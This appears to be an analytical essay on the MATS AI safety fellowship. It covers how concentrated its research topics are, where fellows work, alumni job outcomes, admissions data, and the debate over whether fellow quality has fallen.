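MATS trains a large part of the field, so it will look concentrated whenever the field is. Comparing it with similar programs is a better test. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) labels the publicly listed projects and mentor streams of MATS and three other programs (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. It uses the same labels for all four, which avoids a problem with MATS's own figures, whose categories kept changing. But the public lists show what mentors offer, which may be more balanced than what fellows end up doing.

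MATS seems to have been less focused on interpretability than some similar programs in 2023. That summer, mechanistic interpretability was the subject of 14 of ARENA's 16 final projects, but only about a fifth of those at MATS. The two are not fully comparable, because ARENA is a short course and its students chose projects partly for practice. Still, enthusiasm for interpretability clearly extended well beyond MATS, so MATS is very unlikely to have been its only cause. MATS compares less well on policy, since ERA's plans show that a fellowship in the same field could make governance its main subject.

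A small group of people can also choose a wide variety of topics. In summer 2026, a group of mentors led by Anthropic shared one application and formed what MATS called the "megastream." Its topics ranged from control to the welfare of AI models. At the start of the program, Anthropic ran a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects to the fellows. Fellows could also pitch their own, but most of the ideas came from a fairly small professional network.

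### One community in Berkeley

There is little direct evidence on whether living and working in Berkeley makes fellows think alike. But Kidd said that governance researchers might be reluctant to mentor because of the program's association with "the Berkeley longtermist/rationalist scene." Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and the rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong. Kidd said MATS was considering ways to support governance researchers who did not want to be linked with either group. If he was right, the program's social setting had already narrowed its choice of mentors, and therefore its choice of research.

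MATS's analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. These references were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of fellows, and most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for other parts of the application. The analysis still recommended pointing them out to the people who rank applicants. Researchers at safety organizations may be good judges of who will do well, but highlighting their references also favors applicants who already know someone in the field.

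MATS says that most fellows take part from Berkeley. It strongly encourages them to attend in person, because daily contact with other fellows and the wider AI safety community is a core part of the program, but it allows remote work case by case. Foreign fellows can get visa support for Berkeley but not for London, which probably adds to the concentration in Berkeley.

The extension is more geographically spread out than the main program. According to MATS's *Winter 2024* page, most fellows in that round's extension worked at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. The extension accounts for more of fellows' total time than the three-month main program, so looking only at the main program overstates how much of MATS takes place in the Bay Area. But a fellow who moves from Berkeley to LISA is still surrounded by AI safety researchers, many of whom know the same people and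 read the same forums, so the London office does not necessarily bring in people who think differently.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that newer fellows know too little about the community's central arguments. Both worries could be right if fellows adopt the community's choice of research topics without learning the reasons for it. To find out, MATS could ask fellows in Berkeley, London and elsewhere about their views on arrival and again several months later. In its summer 2023 survey, fellows' self-rated understanding of the main alignment agendas rose by an average of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale, but fellows can understand more agendas and still agree with everyone else about which ones matter.

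## Does MATS train too many junior researchers, or select the wrong ones?

The complaints about the number of fellows and the choice of fellows have different remedies. If there are too many juniors, MATS should train fewer of them or admit people with more experience. If too many fellows understand little about the risks from AI, or don't much care about them, MATS could stay the same size and change how it selects fellows.

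### Are there enough jobs?

In its May 2023 post on "mass movement building," MATS replied that alumni had already started three teams or organizations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. It expected more organizations and funders to enter the field and wanted competent safety researchers to join them early. It also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills that would help them get alignment jobs later. This standard is lenient because most technical jobs teach such skills.

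About five months after MATS's spring 2024 extension ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered questions from MATS about their work. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid position. The extension fellows were a fairly select group, because each had needed independent funding as well as a mentor's endorsement.

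Many alumni working full-time on AI safety didn't have jobs. A third of those who answered were doing independent research, close to the 29% in the survey of earlier alumni, and 22% were pursuing PhDs. One to three people worked at established organizations (the retrospective's figures differ), although almost all the fellows surveyed at the end of the extension had hoped to join one. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded, though one person joined a lab to do work other than safety.

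Eighteen people answered, so each accounts for more than five percentage points. The group also leaves out fellows who found jobs straight after the main program and didn't need an extension. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a failure of its own career support and partly to the gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of people who want them.

That gap may have widened. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so even the lowest estimate for fellows is half the highest estimate for the field. Some people complete several fellowships, and some programs are part-time, but the field would still have to grow very fast to employ most fellows. MATS trains only a minority of them, roughly a hundred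 a round, so admitting fewer would not remove the surplus.

### Why organizations short of people turn juniors away

For its 2026 study of hiring needs, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said organizations lacked senior people who could supervise others, and so hired very selectively even when they had money. The study summarizes impressions, but it explains how the field can have too few supervisors and too many junior researchers at the same time.

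If the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 500 trained juniors are looking for work, 300 of them find jobs and 200 don't. Organizations still have more research to do than people to do it, so they say they are short of talent. But they can't use the other 200 without more supervisors, who take years to develop.

The shortage also makes employers cautious. A bad hire takes up a supervisor's time as well as a salary, so organizations look for people who can work almost independently from the start. This is why trusted references matter so much, and why a fellowship can be valuable even to someone who learns little during it. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

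AI may make this worse. According to the study, senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and leave others to rewrite. Organizations expected that they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

At about 120 fellows per round, going from two rounds a year to three immediately raises the annual number of fellows from about 240 to about 360, while any effect on the supply of supervisors will take years. The program also needs more supervision to run the extra round. The autumn 2026 round lasts ten weeks, and the summer 2026 and winter 2027 rounds last twelve each, so a mentor who took fellows in all three would supervise them for 34 weeks, not counting extensions. MATS can reduce this load by using different mentors and giving fellows research managers. It also supervises some people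 who could not get supervision from an employer because the employer has no vacancies.

MATS has also begun to train people for other roles. *Founding and Field-Building*, the page for its new founding track, describes organizations as "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling." If the track produces good managers, they could create jobs for researchers who can't find work now. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued for growth and wrote that he would still expect it to do more good overall even if it lowered the average quality of researchers.

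### The dispute over falling standards

MATS had also replied in 2023 to the worry that newcomers would defer to their mentors and reason badly. It said it told fellows to "download but don't defer," meaning to learn how a mentor thinks without simply adopting the mentor's views. Fellows had to write a research plan that named a threat from AI and explained how their project would help. MATS also mixed people from different streams in its housing and discussion groups, and required fellows to know the material in an introductory AI safety course.

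MATS later relaxed the reading requirement. In its 2024 study of hiring needs, yams, Jones and colleagues reported that fellows found readings and seminars less valuable when mandatory, so MATS preferred to make them optional. Simon Lermen, the former fellow who thought MATS lacked a research direction, had to take an online safety course before MATS 4.0 in 2023, but not before MATS 8.0 in 2025.

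In November 2025, Kidd argued that the field could grow without losing quality if programs such as MATS kept their standards high. Habryka replied that this would not work, because rejected applicants would try to game selection. He cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If applicants know that a program rewards coding scores and safety credentials, more of them will acquire them just to get in.

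Kidd said that the standard at MATS had risen in every round for four years. Habryka was astonished by this, and thought it was "very very obvious" that the median fellow had become worse over the last few rounds. He said that by the end of the program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He conceded that they might be better machine learning researchers than early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field.

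Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows. He said MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The share of mentor applicants it accepted had fallen from 100% to 27%. He also said that fellows' coding scores, ratings from mentors and success in finding jobs had all consistently improved.

The acceptance rate can't settle whether MATS selects the right people. MATS had 31 fellows in summer 2022 and 98 in summer 2025, which, given its acceptance rates, implies about 94 applicants in 2022 and about 2,300 in 2025. Suppose that 60 of the 94 had thought seriously about AI risk, but only 300 of the 2,300 had. If MATS selected for some unrelated skill, the share of fellows who had thought seriously about AI risk would fall from 64% to 13%, even as the acceptance rate fell from about 33% to about 4%. Habryka also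 said his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, because a more sought-after program gives people more reason to game it.

He had a similar objection to the mentor ratings. He suggested they might have risen because MATS had more mentors who wanted only machine learning skill and because it had become better at finding fellows to suit them. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug." He agreed that most mentors cared more about carrying out research than about knowing AI safety strategy, and thought fellows were right to spend more time on experiments than on strategy papers.

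Both could be right, because a program can select better experimenters over time even as the share who can explain why the experiments matter falls. Habryka also thought that MATS was badly placed to notice such a change, because almost none of its staff were strong researchers. The program therefore depends on its mentors' judgment, and employers who mainly want people to carry out existing plans have little reason to ask for strategists.

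### What the admissions data show

The unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS's admissions that looked at references also provides data for checking some of this. The table combines two of its parts, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* and *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. CodeSignal is a commercial coding test. A correlation of 0 means fellows' coding scores had no relationship with their mentors' later ratings, and 1 would mean a perfect match.

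| Round | Average mentor rating (out of 10) | Fellows rated 8 or higher | Correlation of coding score with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.20 | 22% | – |
| 7.0 | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 7.52 | 40% | +0.02 |

Mentor ratings rose and then fell between rounds 6.0 and 8.0, the latest round to have finished when Kidd and Habryka argued, so they supported neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. Kidd may have had the longer period since 2022 in mind. The ratings also come from different mentors each round. Habryka suggested looking separately at mentors who took fellows in several rounds, but nobody has published those ratings.

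Even steady ratings would not resolve his complaint. Mentors score fellows on knowledge of their field, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but MATS found that these scores mostly rise and fall together. A mentor impressed by someone's experiments probably gives them high marks in the other areas too. MATS would have to ask fellows directly to find out whether they can explain the risks.

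The coding results weaken one of Kidd's arguments. In rounds 7.0 to 9.0, an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test in 70% to 78% of random pairings, so the test clearly predicted admission. But scores barely predicted how mentors later rated admitted applicants. MATS had been moving toward such tests since its winter 2023–24 round, when it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability.

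Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Selection could produce this pattern even if good programmers care just as much about AI risk, because someone with a poor coding score probably needed another strength to get in, and commitment may have been one. The comparison also covers only 57 to 71 fellows a round and nobody MATS turned away, so the coding test could still be useful for ruling out very weak programmers.

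Predicting who will become a good researcher is hard. One senior researcher compared first impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers with later opinions of them. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more out of ten. The two who did best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average."

### Do fellows need to care about the risks?

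Lermen, who took part in MATS 4.0 and 8.0, thought Habryka's claim was "sadly somewhat true," since he had met people in 8.0 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk. But he also thought most fellows were very concerned about it. When a reader asked whether "most" meant closer to 55% or 80%, he said "probably closer to 55%." This wasn't entirely new, since people thoroughly convinced of the danger had been a minority in 4.0 as well.

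He guessed that quality had fallen slightly between the two rounds. MATS 4.0 had more very incompetent people, but also more who impressed him greatly. Similarly, another commenter thought that early fellows were probably a little worse on average but more varied, so the early rounds produced more outstanding people. If a few exceptional researchers account for most of a program's impact, that impact could fall even as the average fellow improves. The commenter described this as mostly armchair reasoning.

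Lermen wanted MATS to state plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who just wanted the fellowship for their résumé. He also proposed testing applicants, without internet access or AI help, on questions such as why reinforcement learning might make a system seek power, or why humanity might get only one chance to align a system smarter than itself.

Critics of the test thought applicants could easily prepare for it. One also argued that people can do useful safety work without believing in existential risk, such as building software for alignment researchers. In this view, the field has enough good ideas and mainly lacks people who can carry them out. Someone objected that none of the ideas seemed likely to solve alignment. A defender of this view replied that "good" meant useful and achievable, and that many small advances might be enough.

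Another commenter thought the case for considering motivation was stronger at an early-career program than at a company. A manager can direct an employee, but MATS has little control over its fellows once they leave. People who don't care about the risks will tend to follow money and prestige, which could easily lead them to capabilities work. This is a good reason to consider motivation even when a fellow's MATS project doesn't depend on it.

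One MATS mentor cared less about whether fellows worried about existential risk than whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. At a recent poster session, the mentor found most of the projects "shallow." Three months is a short time for deep work, but the mentor also blamed incentives, since a finished project helps fellows' careers more than time spent thinking, even if their mentor wants them to think. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting around thinking about AI safety, and had recently chosen fellows who would be happy to do the same.

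The program adds to this pressure by having fellows compete for places in the extension while the main program is still going on. A commenter thought this would make it hard to interest fellows in strategy discussions, and Kidd acknowledged that workshops and reading groups on strategy had drawn little interest compared with seminars. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS listed an emphasis on "legible outputs," such as papers, among the things it should continue.

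### Selection in 2026

Kidd thought demand might shift back toward strategic judgment as AI took over more routine research. MATS calls researchers who run many quick experiments Iterators, those who develop new research directions Connectors, and those who manage people and projects Amplifiers. In 2024, employers mostly wanted Iterators. Few wanted Connectors, and one employer told MATS there were already many "idea guys" without very good ideas. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

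MATS's admissions have changed only partly in that direction. For summer 2026, it introduced a central review in which AI models screened and then scored applications. In the experimental track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%, with nothing specifically for understanding AI risk. MATS also offered mentors an optional test of "research taste," the ability to choose promising questions.

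The application asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS compared their answers with its own ordering. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors wanted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth for agreement with that ordering and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The relationship was weaker among applicants who reached the final stage. The question may help identify applicants who know the field, but it measures agreement with MATS more directly than understanding. Anyone who reads the forums could also guess some of the expected answers.

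There is some evidence of the gaming that Habryka warned about. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a "Cheated" category in the test's results for misuse of AI tools, and people who cheated on the coding test received a score of zero. The analysis doesn't report how many people cheated. It recommends that MATS give the coding test less weight or drop it, keep the question about risks and clarify its policy on AI use. It also mentions an internal memo that called for MATS to filter more strictly for commitment to AI safety.

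MATS may not have much room to choose different fellows without overruling its mentors. *10.0 process & design questions* reports that 189 of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 were ranked by at least one mentor, and that 126 received offers. MATS therefore made offers to two thirds of the people its mentors said they wanted. Mentors might have accepted others if asked, but Kidd has described mentors as the program's main client and said that MATS can't make them work with fellows they don't like.

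MATS (2026) has opened a 6-to-24-month residency for sustained research, for fellows who want more time to think. In the main program, mentors still rank the applicants to their streams for winter 2027, so each mentor will largely decide how much an applicant's understanding of AI risk counts.
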